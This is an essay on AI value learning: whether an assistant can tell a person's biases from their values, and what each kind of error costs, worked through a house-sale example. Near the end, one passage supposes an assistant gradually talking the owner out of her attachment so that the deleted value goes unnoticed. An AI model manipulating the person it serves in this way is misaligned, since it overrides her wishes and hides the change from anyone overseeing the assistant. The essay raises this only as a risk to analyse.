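An assistant that cannot choose between the rows also cannot protect itself by acting cautiously. Suppose its plan is worth $V$ under some reward function $R$, and the best and worst possible plans are worth $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$. If $R$ is correct, the assistant's regret, or how far its plan falls short of the best one, is $V_{\max} - V$. If $-R$ is correct, the worst plan becomes the best one and the regret is $V - V_{\min}$. The two regrets always add up to $V_{\max} - V_{\min}$, so at least one of them is half that total or more. Tossing a coin over the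 house would only guarantee that the assistant's regret is half the total on average, whichever reward function is correct.

The candidate rewards here lead to opposite actions, so this ambiguity is more serious than that of the reward models described earlier, where adding ten to every score changes nothing.

In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes a simple agent with the same problem. It presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then moves to a second button, and goes back if the outsider presses the switch again. The agent may want to press whichever button the outsider has selected, or it may always want to press the first button, and the switch makes it press the wrong one. The party-goer in Evans's example is similar, with the friend's invitation as the switch.

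### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often have many explanations for the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Infinitely many curves pass through any ten points, but if the points lie on a straight line, the line is a good guess. One might hope that simplicity would also favor "she likes her house" over "she hates her house and always does the opposite of what she wants".

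Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, so the simplest explanation is the one with the shortest program. Suppose that somebody wrote down the true planner and reward function. A short program could turn them into the person's policy, by applying one to the other. Another short program could turn the policy into any of the first three rows of the table. For the indifferent row, it only has to add "whatever the reward is, do this". So, if $K$ stands for complexity,

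$$K(\text{indifferent pair}) \;\le\; K(\text{true pair}) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of the two conversion programs. The same is true of the rational and anti-rational pairs. Reversing the signs of the true planner and the true reward also takes only a few extra symbols, so simplicity cannot separate what a person wants from its exact opposite.

They also argue that the true pair is probably much more complex than the silly ones. A policy records that people offer more for a bottle of wine after seeing a high number. The true pair must also specify how much of the increase is a mistake, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures disagree about what counts as a mistake, and one person's answer may change with the order of the questions. This claim about complexity is a conjecture supported by examples. The rest of the argument, like any claim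 about simplicity, depends on the choice of programming language. But in any language that keeps the conversions short, the true pair can be at most slightly simpler than the silly ones, and that difference is far too small to rely on.

Several repairs fail for similar reasons. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help much, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex rules out the first three rows, but it still allows mixtures, such as an owner who is fully rational on weekdays and indifferent at weekends. A more promising repair requires a simple reward function that the person is good at maximizing. But this assumes that people are good at getting what they want, and it may identify money, or something else useful for almost any purpose, as what they want for its own sake.

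### What a normative assumption adds

People often judge one another's mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from behaviour alone, and call these "normative assumptions". These may concern which rewards are likely, such as "people rarely want to be poor", or what roughly sensible behaviour looks like.

In experiments on anchoring, people who have just thought about the last digits of their social security number offer more for goods if those digits are high. Armstrong writes in one of two essays titled *Normative assumptions* that almost everyone considers this a bias and almost nobody a value. In the other *Normative assumptions* essay, he keeps the behaviour the same but changes its cause. The seller compliments some buyers and insults others, and the flattered buyers pay more. In a third version, everyone also knows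 that the exchange will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong calls the response to random digits a bias and the response to public insults perfectly rational, and places the response to private insults somewhere in between.

The sums of money could be identical in all three versions. But most people think random digits have nothing to do with what a bottle of wine is worth, while a person can reasonably care about being insulted in public. A system that learned only from prices would miss this difference.

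Evidence about how a person reasons might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and one unlikely hand would beat hers. She calls. If she wants money, she has probably concluded from the cards that she will win. If she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win, she has probably concluded from his confidence that she will lose. The two goals are opposites in this hand, yet they lead to the same move through different reasoning. Someone who could read her thoughts could tell which goal she had, provided they knew which thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob.

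People would normally try to tell whether Alice's play reflects a bias or a value by watching her in other games, such as ones where she already knows what Bob is holding. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would usually work for a human observer, but only because the observer already assumes a lot about what people are like. Armstrong later proposed a procedure for combining preferences that identifies them from people's mental models, and he acknowledges that defining preferences this way is itself a normative assumption.

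### Writing the biases into the model

The practical question is how much a system can learn once somebody supplies some assumptions. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a planner with two possible flaws, false beliefs and inconsistent impatience.

They model impatience by hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of anything that arrives after a delay $d$ by

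$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

where a larger $k$ means more impatience. If $k = 1$ and delays are in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the person takes $100 today instead. But $100 in 30 days is worth about $3.23 now and $110 in 31 days about $3.44, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind.

Evans and colleagues placed such agents on a small street map with a vegetarian café and two donut shops. A naive agent sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and gives in. A sophisticated agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. The learning system calculates how probable the observed route is under many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and random error. If it observes the naive route and rules out large random errors, it infers that the agent prefers the café, because the agent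 headed there, but not very strongly, because the agent didn't walk past the donuts.

In the last experiment by Evans and colleagues, the agent ate donuts on two trips and took the long route to the café on a third. Under a model without inconsistent impatience, the agent prefers donuts and the café trip is random error. Their model, which includes inconsistent impatience, gave a 59 percent probability that the agent prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 27 agreed. Evans and colleagues present this as a match, but it is hardly different from an even split. Their first experiment is better evidence. In it, 120 people were told that the agent knew the area and were shown earlier trips suggesting that it liked the café. They rated temptation as the best explanation of the donut trip.

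The system can do this because its designers decided that impatience does not count and that what the agent really wants is the undiscounted satisfaction of each meal. Someone who thinks that lunch is for enjoying donuts could reply that the long detour was the mistake. Evans and colleagues also tested their system against human judgment, so at best it could reproduce the normative assumptions that people already share. They list finding a better standard as a priority. Three years later, Evans told Davey that one of their results was "realizing that this is very difficult" and understanding why.

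### Learning the biases from data

A list of known biases will leave some out, and the wrong list can be worse than none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. People's tendency to underestimate how long work will take easily explains this. A system that modeled only impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

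Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around a 14-by-14 grid with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or too cautious. Half of the 12 also made random errors. The researchers trained a neural network to infer how each kind of person planned and what they wanted. They then computed the best plan for the inferred rewards and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward it earned.

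| What the system assumed about the planner | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| The person plans perfectly | 67% |
| The person makes only random errors | 80% |
| The person plans as they did in 7,000 other tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| The person plans nearly perfectly, with the details learned from data | 86% |
| Nothing, with everything learned from data | 3% |

The last row is close to what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. It also shows why good predictions are not enough. When the simulated person planned perfectly, the system that assumed nothing predicted 72 percent of their moves on new maps, while the one that started from near-perfect planning predicted about 64 percent. Yet the first system had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

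The middle rows are more encouraging, since they show that a system can learn unfamiliar biases if it starts with a modest assumption. But the neural network planned imprecisely. For a person who planned perfectly, replacing it with an exact planner raised the score from about 87 percent to 98 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning a bias, and they recommended an approach between a fixed list of biases and pure learning. They also assumed that each person has the same bias in every task, which they admit is a strong assumption, and they tested only simulated people.

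Later work has mostly changed the assumptions without removing the need for them. *Human irrationality* (2021) shows that a biased person can be easier to learn from than a rational one. In one example, a rational person keeps away from a hole regardless of how much two nearby prizes are worth, so an observer learns nothing about the prizes. An optimist risks the hole to get the more valuable one. But the observer needs to know that the person is an optimist, or it may overestimate how much they want the prize.

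To get guarantees for people who are still learning, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume either that the person's average shortfall from the best possible result shrinks towards zero, or that their behaviour settles into good choices with random errors. Both assumptions imply that people's habits eventually reveal what they want. That seems fair for someone learning chess, but for the house owner it would mean treating any bias that has lasted for decades as a value.

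### Purifying preferences

Economists face a version of this problem. They traditionally judged a policy by how well it satisfied people's preferences, which became difficult once experiments showed that preferences change with how a choice is presented. Many behavioural economists responded by trying to work out what people would have chosen without errors of reasoning, and judging policies by that. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this practice preference purification and criticise it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*.

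Infante and colleagues also describe a more cautious standard from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. It separates the options themselves from "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may change a choice but which the economist considers irrelevant to what is good for the person. One option counts as better than another only if the person still prefers it when those conditions change. If the preference changes, Bernheim and Rangel tell the economist to accept the ambiguity.

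A person who gave both median answers in the mug experiment would keep the mug at $2 whether they owned it or not, and would take the money at $8 either way. At $5 they would keep the mug as an owner but take the money as a chooser. The standard therefore does not settle the choice for amounts between $3.12 and $7.12. If the same ratio applied to the house, the standard would not settle the choice for offers between about £307,000 and £700,000, a range that includes both offers the owner has received.

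Bernheim and Rangel suggest narrowing such gaps by ignoring choices people made when something impaired their attention, their understanding or their ability to carry out a decision. This would help if the owner had refused while drunk, but it helps less with the endowment effect, because owning a house does not stop anyone from understanding an offer. Calling ownership an ancillary condition also requires the normative assumption that it should not matter.

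Infante and colleagues think there is often no true preference for purification to recover. The gap between the two mug prices looks irrational, they say, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. They accept that if two companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has clearly made a mistake. But that judgment relies on an objective ranking of the options, which doesn't exist for the mugs.

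Infante and colleagues' main argument uses an imaginary man called Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is nearer the front of the counter. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, define a bad decision as one that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues give Joe all of these and call him SuperReasoner. He knows exactly what cake will do to his health and how much he will enjoy it, but he still has Joe's feelings, including his inclination towards whatever is nearest the front. If his reasons don't settle whether cake is better than fruit, he makes no error by following that inclination, so his choices can remain inconsistent even though his reasoning is perfect.

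They argue that anyone who insists Joe must have a consistent underlying preference is imagining a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychology gives no reason to believe that such an agent exists.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of the people they criticised, had defended purified preferences as a measure of welfare but had doubts about nudging. Their reply to him, *On the Econ within* (2016), acknowledges that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticised. *The econ within or the econ above* defends purified preferences in a different way. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which is reasoning well, from structural rationality, which is having attitudes that fit together. Purified preferences could then be the ones a person would have if their attitudes were coherent, an idea that doesn't require belief in an inner agent.

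This seems to answer the psychological complaint. It is less helpful to an assistant that has to act, because there is usually more than one way to make attitudes coherent. The mug owner could consistently value the mug at $7.12 or at $3.12. Choosing between them requires a further reason, and such reasons vary a good deal from case to case.

### Hard cases

For possessions, much depends on how the owner would feel after a sale. If the house owner would miss the place for years, she would suffer a real loss by her own standards, even if ownership alone caused the attachment. If she would stop thinking about it within a month, her price reflects a false prediction about her feelings. Kahneman and colleagues found that ownership makes things more painful to give up, which is compatible with both cases. Her refusals to sell don't show how long the pain would last, but people who have sold similar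 houses could provide some evidence.

Loss aversion can decide medical treatment. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal for a doctor who must choose for an unconscious patient, using the patient's earlier and slightly inconsistent answers about risky treatments. The doctor would measure how much extra weight the patient gave to losses, then remove it. Suppose that an operation is equally likely to add three years to the patient's life or take two away. With equal weights, the average result is a gain of half a year:

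$$0.5 \times 3 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0.5$$

If the patient counts losses double, the same sum gives $0.5 \times 3 - 0.5 \times 4 = -0.5$, and the operation looks like a bad idea. The patient's life may therefore depend on whether the doubling is a mistake. If the doubling disappears when a researcher describes the same outcomes as gains, it probably comes from the wording. But if the patient has plans for those two years, such as seeing a grandchild start school, it isn't obviously irrational to guard them more closely than years they never expected to have.

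Risk aversion has the same ambiguity. *Terminal Bias*, a blog post that criticises people for treating biases as values, calls risk aversion a bias in an agent whose goals don't include avoiding risk. That is true, but it doesn't help a value learner, which doesn't yet know the agent's goals. Someone who would rather save 50 lives for certain than have an even chance of saving 100 has not made an arithmetic error, since both options save 50 lives on average.

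Insensitivity to the number of victims looks more like a bias. Suppose a woman gives £40 to an appeal for 100 flood victims and £45 to an appeal for 10,000. A system that treats her donations as a measure of value would conclude that helping two separate groups of 100, worth £80, is better than helping 10,000 people. She would almost certainly be appalled by this. But correcting her by raising the second donation to £4,000 would be wrong too, because £45 may be what she is willing to spend on charity that month. A system could separate her insensitivity to numbers from her budget by asking which group she would help if she could only help one.

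Some people also ignore numbers on purpose. A surgeon who refuses to kill one patient for organs that would save five may also refuse if they would save 50. Like the donor's choice, the surgeon's depends little on how many people would be saved. But the surgeon can give a reason for this, which is that nobody may use a patient that way. Many philosophers would agree, while some utilitarians would call the refusal a bias left over from evolution or upbringing. An engineer who uses "lives saved" as the standard for detecting errors has taken a side in this dispute, perhaps without noticing.

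Armstrong's example of a fairground ride is smaller but in some ways harder. These rides are extremely safe, so a rider's fear is out of proportion to the danger, which would normally be enough to call it a bias. Few people want to be too afraid to get on, but most don't want the ride to feel perfectly safe and bland either. They want some fear, even though the facts don't justify it. A system that can only classify the fear as a bias or a value will get this wrong, because removing all of it would be a deletion error and keeping all of it might be a retention error.

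### If there are no true values to find

Charlie Steiner, who has written a series of essays on value learning, thinks that a person has no true set of values apart from some model of that person. He therefore rejects the usual picture, in which each person has such a set somewhere inside and the system's job is to match it. A human being is a physical object that behaves like something with goals only under fairly ordinary conditions. To infer a person's values, someone must decide which physical system counts as the person, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend their preferences to situations nobody has faced. Steiner sees no single right way to make these decisions, and different ways can lead to very different values.

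One could object that this only shows that values are hard to infer. Some preferences also seem unaffected, since almost any sensible model of a person will include a wish not to be injured for no reason. But the view requires only that sensible models sometimes disagree and that no further fact about the person decides between them, as may be the case for SuperReasoner and the cake. Armstrong's position is fairly close to this, since he says that his procedure constructs a utility function for a person rather than discovering one.

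Deletion error and retention error then need new definitions, because neither can mean a mismatch with a hidden list. One could compare the system's model of a person with how that person would want others to interpret them. A nervous flyer who wishes the fear would go away accepts a model that treats it as a bias, so a system that ignores the fear has not deleted a value. This approach depends on the person's meta-preferences, but they may have none on the matter, or several that conflict.

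A system could also look for agreement between models, much as Bernheim and Rangel look for choices that stay the same when conditions change. If something is a value in every reasonable model of a person, leaving it out is clearly a deletion error. Ned's wish to die at home is probably such a value. If the models differ, the system has to choose a standard, and learning more about the person may not make that choice easier.

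Armstrong's fear of losing a valid preference still makes sense on this view. If the assistant sold the house and the owner grieved for it, her grief would be real whatever anyone thought about planners and rewards. But suppose the assistant assigns a 60 percent probability to her attachment being a value. Part of that number is an ordinary prediction, such as how she would feel a year after moving. The rest depends on how much weight the assistant's designers give to what she wants as the owner, compared with what she would choose if she had never owned the house.

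## The argument that losing a value is worse than keeping a bias

A probability of 60 percent does not tell the assistant what to do about the offer of £400,000. It also needs to know how bad each mistake would be. Armstrong thinks that deleting a value is usually the worse mistake, and his reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A value learner cannot confidently class some of a person's preferences as values or biases.
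2. Dropping a preference that is really a value can cost most of what matters.
3. Keeping a preference that is really a bias costs little.
4. So a value learner should keep the preferences it is unsure about.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports premise 1, and the theorems about incomplete goals show how premise 2 could be true. Premise 3 is mostly an empirical claim, which Armstrong defends in *The low cost of human preference incoherence* with what he calls a "weak analogy". But even if all three premises are true, the conclusion might not follow, because it depends on how "most of what matters" compares with "little".

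### A threshold for keeping preferences

Suppose that a preference is a value with probability $p$ and a bias otherwise. Let $L$ be what the person loses if the system drops a valid preference, and $R$ what they lose if it keeps a mistaken one. Keeping the preference costs $(1-p)R$ on average, and dropping it costs $pL$. Keeping is better when $(1-p)R < pL$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{R}{R+L}$$

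If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent and the system should go with whichever explanation is more likely. If $L$ is 99 times $R$, the threshold is 1 percent, and the system should keep even a preference that is almost certainly a bias.

Acting on the less likely possibility can be reasonable. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. Pauker and Kassirer proposed the same threshold for medical decisions about half a century ago, but it is not widely used outside teaching. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) explains that a doctor should treat a patient if the probability of disease is above $1/(r+1)$, where $r$ is the harm of failing to treat a sick patient divided by the harm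 of treating a healthy one. This is the formula above with $r = L/R$.

Nixon and colleagues also suggest a way to use the rule when nobody can put numbers on how bad each error would be. They start with the probability $p$ and ask whether the first error is at least $(1-p)/p$ times as bad as the second. In their example, a healthy woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6 percent chance of developing them. Antibiotics make sense only if leaving her untreated when she needs them would be about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. Nixon and colleagues doubt that it would be, and recommend waiting. By the same reasoning, a system should keep a preference that is 5 percent likely to be a value only if deleting a value would be at least 19 times as bad as keeping a bias.

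The house is an easier case because both errors can be measured in money. Suppose the house is worth £700,000 to the owner if her attachment is a value and £307,000 if it is a bias. Selling for £400,000 would lose her £300,000 if it is a value, and refusing would lose her £93,000 if it is a bias. The assistant should therefore refuse if the probability that her attachment is a value is above 93/393, or about 24 percent. An assistant that is 60 percent sure it is a value should refuse £400,000. At an offer of £600,000, the threshold rises to about 75 percent, and the same assistant should sell.

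If she refuses, she would still have a house worth £307,000 to her, so $R$ should not count the whole £400,000 as lost. Counting all of it is an easy mistake, and it would raise the threshold from 24 to 57 percent. Elkan warns against measuring different losses from different starting points in this way.

There is a gap between premise 2 and the formula. The premise claims only that dropping a value *can* cost most of what matters, but $L$ is an average over all the valid preferences that the system might be looking at. Yudkowsky himself expected some deletions to be harmless. Suppose that one valid preference in 20 is essential, so that dropping it loses everything, while dropping any of the others loses 5 percent. If the system cannot tell which kind it has, $L$ is

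$$0.05 \times 100\% + 0.95 \times 5\% = 9.75\%$$

If keeping a bias also causes a 5 percent loss, the threshold is about 34 percent. That still favours keeping preferences, but much less strongly than in the worst case.

### Three ways for values to combine

The size of each error also depends on how the things people value combine. In an invented example, a system divides one unit of resources among the goods on its list, always in the best way for that list, and the amount of each good equals the resources it receives. A deletion error removes a real good from the list, while a retention error adds a spurious one that uses resources but is worth nothing. The table gives the loss from each error as a percentage of what the system would achieve with the correct list.

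| How the goods combine | Loss from dropping a real good | Loss from adding a spurious good | Keep if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of ten goods | 100% | 9.1% | 8% |
| Sum of the square roots of ten goods | 5.1% | 4.7% | 48% |
| Weighted sum of two goods | 10% | 100% | 91% |

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten goods. With the correct list, each good gets a tenth of the resources and the mean is 0.1. If the system drops one good, that good gets nothing, so the mean is zero however much the other nine receive. If the system adds a spurious eleventh good, each good gets an eleventh of the resources and the mean falls by 9.1 percent, to 1/11. Dropping a good is therefore 11 times as bad as adding a spurious one, so the threshold is 1/12 and Armstrong's advice works well.

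Adding up the square roots of the shares gives each good diminishing returns, but lets the other goods make up for a missing one. Ten equal shares produce $10\sqrt{0.1} \approx 3.16$. If the system drops a good, the other nine produce $9\sqrt{1/9} = 3$, a loss of 5.1 percent. If it adds a spurious one, the ten real goods produce $10\sqrt{1/11} \approx 3.02$, a loss of 4.7 percent. The two errors are almost equally bad, so the system should keep a preference only if it is at least about as likely as not to be a value.

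In the weighted sum, one good is worth 1 per unit, the other is worth 0.9, and neither has diminishing returns. The best plan spends everything on the first good, for a total of 1. A system that drops this good spends everything on the second and gets 0.9. But a system that adds a spurious good with a weight of 1.1 spends everything on that and achieves nothing. If a doubtful good of weight 1.1 has probability $p$ of being genuine, spending everything on it is worth $1.1p$ on average. This is better than spending everything on the certain good, which is worth 1, only if $p$ is above 1/1.1, or about 91 percent.

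The result in that last case depends mostly on the weights. A spurious good of weight 0.95 would be harmless because the system would never put any resources into it, and dropping the real good of weight 0.9 would be harmless for the same reason. A comment on Armstrong's post *All I know is Goodhart* makes a similar point about a proxy that leaves out one of two goods. If neither good has diminishing returns and they compete for the same resources, maximising the proxy does harm only when the neglected good is worth more per unit than the other.

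### Which of these is most like human value?

Armstrong argues in the same post that the asymmetry has to come from some knowledge about human values. If a system knows only that its proxy is wrong somewhere, and considers an error in one direction exactly as likely as the opposite error, the two possibilities cancel out and it maximises the proxy anyway. He thinks people also know that pushing a proxy to extremes tends to damage what they care about. For example, a factory that maximises "straight pieces of metal" as a proxy for nails will make very few nails.

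In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), Armstrong considers why people expect this damage. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.) He imagines a robot that is unsure which of two reward functions is correct. One rewards each turn spent in a square on the left, and the other rewards each turn spent in a square on the right. If the left one is even slightly more probable, the robot's best plan is to go left and stay there. Although this looks like reckless neglect of the right-hand square, Armstrong argues that a supporter of either function would have agreed to the robot staying on the more probable side before knowing which side that was, because walking back and forth wastes turns in the middle.

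If the rewards have even mild diminishing returns, the best plan changes completely, and the robot keeps returning to both squares. Armstrong suggests that people fear single-minded optimisation because they know their own values have diminishing returns too. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun would be worse than one with both.

That seems right, and it makes the weighted sum a poor model of human value as a whole. But it does not give Armstrong a low threshold, because diminishing returns alone lead to the square-root case, where the threshold is 48 percent. If friendship and fun were the only two goods and value were the sum of their square roots, a universe without fun would lose about 29 percent of the value. It would lose nearly all the value only if no amount of friendship could make up for having no fun at all.

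In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, suggests that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose there are five factors and each is a random number between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, although one in a thousand scores 0.48 or more.

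Forethought compares this to a person whose life goes well in every way except that they have chronic pain or severe depression. Their wellbeing may be closer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives. This is a good reason to think that some goods depend on one another, but not as strongly as the geometric mean implies, since a life with chronic pain is usually still worth a great deal. If dropping one good halved the total, and adding a spurious one still reduced it by 9.1 percent, the threshold would be about 15 percent.

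Some of Forethought's other examples count against premise 3. Suppose people are unsure whether achievement and friendship matter for their own sake, or only because they feel good. If they matter in themselves, a future full of blissful machines that do nothing else loses almost all its value. If only the feeling matters, a future of rich and varied human lives wastes most of the resources that could have produced bliss. Keeping achievement on the list therefore also risks a large loss. Forethought concludes that there is often "no safe option", meaning no option that turns out very well on most reasonable moral views.

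Armstrong's more recent treatment does not assume that all values combine in the same way. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), he sorts possible values into those people can trade against one another, which are the $a$ terms below; those that are necessary for anything else to count, such as the existence of conscious minds ($b$); and those that become disastrous if they go negative, such as suffering ($c$). Utility is then

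$$U = \Big(\sum_i a_i\Big)\prod_j H(b_j) \;-\; \sum_k e^{-c_k}$$

where $H$ is 0 for a negative number and 1 for a positive one. Losing some of one $a$ costs no more than that amount, and more of another can replace it. If any $b$ goes negative, the whole first part of the sum disappears. The penalty for a negative $c$ grows exponentially.

If human values are a mixture like this, no single threshold fits all of them. The owner's attachment to her house is plausibly a tradeable value, and the prices above roughly show what is at stake. Boredom, Yudkowsky's example of a value without which other good things lose their point, is closer to a necessary one and might deserve protection even at a 1 percent chance of being real. Armstrong finds that a system's estimates of how likely each candidate is to be real can be fairly rough, as long as the system leaves out none that matter. But the categories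 need more care, because a system that treats a necessary value as tradeable may sacrifice it just as if it had left it out. So a system also needs to learn what kind of value a doubtful preference would be if it were valid, which may be harder than learning whether it is valid.

### Mistakes that can be undone

If the assistant sells the house, the owner will probably never get it back, but if it refuses, she can sell next year. This is a reason to treat the two errors differently even if human values combine in the way that makes losing one least harmful.

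Suppose a year is long enough for her to find out how she really feels, waiting costs £10,000 in upkeep, and another buyer will then offer £400,000. Wrongly refusing would cost her £10,000 instead of £93,000, while wrongly selling would still cost £300,000, so the threshold falls from 24 percent to about 3 percent. If the next buyer offers only £350,000, wrongly refusing would cost £60,000 and the threshold would be about 17 percent.

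This supports keeping her preference for now, which is a weaker conclusion than Armstrong's. It gives the assistant a reason to turn down the offer, but not to spend £30,000 on a stairlift and a new bathroom. The case for waiting also depends on learning something in the meantime. Neth makes a related comparison between the value lost by using a proxy and the effort of finding out what really matters. At 60 percent, refusing costs the owner an average of 0.4 × £93,000, or about £37,000, so finding out the truth before the offer lapses would be worth up to that much to her.

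Keeping a bias can also do permanent harm. The owner might fall on the stairs, and a gambler whose assistant respects every bet may lose his house. Many mistaken removals of a value, by contrast, are easy to undo. If a music service wrongly decides that someone plays sad songs only out of habit and stops offering them, the listener can complain and get them back the same day.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows how much harm a fixed, incomplete goal can do, but they also show that people can avoid the harm by replacing the goal at regular intervals. The person chooses each new proxy according to how resources are currently divided. Neth objects that this requires measuring how much each attribute matters at every stage, when the proxy was used because measurement was difficult. He describes a less demanding policy of stopping optimisation as soon as life seems to be getting worse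 and then looking for a better proxy. That might work for the music service, but it would not help with the house, because the owner would not feel worse until somebody else was already living there.

Somebody also has to notice a mistake to undo it. If the assistant gradually talked the owner out of her attachment, she would not complain after the sale, and nobody would discover that the assistant had deleted a value. But a retained bias is also hard to notice, since she keeps getting what she asks for. On a much larger scale, Forethought worries that people in the future could alter their own preferences until mediocre circumstances satisfied them completely.

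The hardest mistakes to reverse would come from lock-in, in which the values guiding the future become fixed. The philosopher William MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, which quotes the passage, describes as contentious the claim that society is plastic now and will become rigid later. If MacAskill is right, a bias that becomes fixed is as permanent as the loss of a value. Reversibility then gives no general reason to prefer keeping a bias to losing a value, though it is a strong reason to delay whatever would make either mistake permanent.

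### Too many preferences to keep

A low threshold lets in many biases. Suppose that a system is certain of ten goods and finds 100 other preferences, each with a 10 percent chance of being a value. If it applies a threshold of 8 percent to each, it keeps all 100, of which about 90 are biases. Under the geometric mean, it divides its resources equally among the 110 goods and preferences. About 90 of those shares go to things worth nothing, so it loses about 82 percent of what it could have achieved. Premise 3 can therefore be false of many biases together even if it is true of each one.

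Under the rule, the system should still keep them. If it dropped all 100, it would almost certainly leave out something essential and lose everything. Each doubtful preference the system accepts also lowers the threshold for accepting the next. When $n$ goods are already on the list, one more spurious good removes only $1/(n+1)$ of the remaining value, which gives a threshold of $1/(n+2)$, or about 8 percent for ten goods and 1 percent for 100.

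Armstrong explores a similar problem in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*. An AI system has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables, with diminishing returns on each. It is told which five variables people care about and that 100 of the other 1,000 also matter, but not which 100. If it optimises only for the five known variables, it spends 200 on each, raising each to about 14, and nothing on the rest. If it maximises the expected average of all 105 that matter, it still favours the five but also spends something on the uncertain ones. It spends almost nothing on what Armstrong calls stiff variables, which take 40 times as much of the budget to raise.

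Armstrong thinks this average ignores the fragility of value, so he replaces it with the lowest of the 105. Since any variable might be the one that matters, the system raises all the ordinary ones equally. It neglects the stiff variables only when there are few of them. With 40, the chance that people care about at least one is nearly 99 percent, and the system has to raise the stiff variables too.

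He thinks this is much closer to what people would want, but it sacrifices a lot of value. His figures fit a rule in which each variable equals the square root of the resources the system puts into it. If none were stiff, a system that knew which 105 variables mattered could raise each of them to about 3.1. A system that has to protect all 1,005 can raise each only to about 1, so it loses roughly two-thirds of the achievable value by putting resources into variables nobody cares about.

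By 2021 Armstrong considered a strict minimum too cautious. If only one of a trillion trillion candidates is necessary, a system that uses the minimum still treats them all as necessary. He preferred to weight the possibilities by probability, and argued that the weights can include any good reason for extra caution.

Weighting also avoids an all-or-nothing choice between keeping and dropping a preference. In the square-root case with ten certain goods, a good that has a 50 percent chance of being real should get about 2.4 percent of the resources, instead of a full share of 9.1 percent. The loss is then about 1 percent whether or not the good is real. With the geometric mean, giving a doubtful eleventh good just 1 percent of the resources cuts the loss from 100 percent to about 12 percent if the good is real, and causes a 1 percent loss if it is not. A small share of the resources can therefore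 give a value a lot of protection, but only when the thing valued can be divided, which the owner's attachment to her house cannot.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that weighting by probability does not fully solve the problem. *AISC team report*, by participants in the AI Safety Camp research programme, explains part of the difficulty. Initial probabilities are notoriously hard to choose, and the actions that look best are usually far from any situation where the designers have data. A threshold of 1 percent makes this worse, because the system has to distinguish a 2 percent chance that something is a value from a 0.5 percent chance. Nobody can judge the house owner's motives that precisely, and the probability depends partly on a normative assumption anyway.

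The list may also contain opposites. Armstrong's model assumes that people only ever want more of a variable, and he acknowledges that it does not cover variables they might want either high or low. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the reverse of any preference fits a person's behaviour equally well. Suppose the assistant gives a 60 percent probability to the owner wanting to stay, and 5 percent to her secretly hoping that someone will make her leave. Both are above a threshold of 1 percent, but the assistant cannot act on both. It has to decide which to give up, and the rule "keep doubtful preferences" does not help it choose.

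## What it costs to keep a mistaken preference

Armstrong's third premise is that keeping a bias does little harm. If that is wrong, $R$ in the threshold formula is larger than he supposed, and the case for keeping doubtful preferences is weaker, however fragile human value is. He defended the premise by comparing biases to clumsy regulations.

### A price control on bread

Suppose a government caps the price of bread and then does nothing more. *The low cost of human preference incoherence* predicts that loaves would gradually shrink and bakeries would sell more cake, or something similar. People would end up with only a slightly worse mix of bread and cake because the market would work around the rule. The losses would be large only if the government kept responding with new rules, first on the size of loaves, then on their quality, then on cake.

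Armstrong thinks biases resemble the single price cap. A system would weigh them against everything else a person wants, so they would have less force than a law. They also tend to be less coherent than other preferences, which leaves gaps of the kind governments already use. For example, most people dislike trading some lives against others, yet health services do it constantly, through bureaucratic procedures that spare any one person the pain of deciding.

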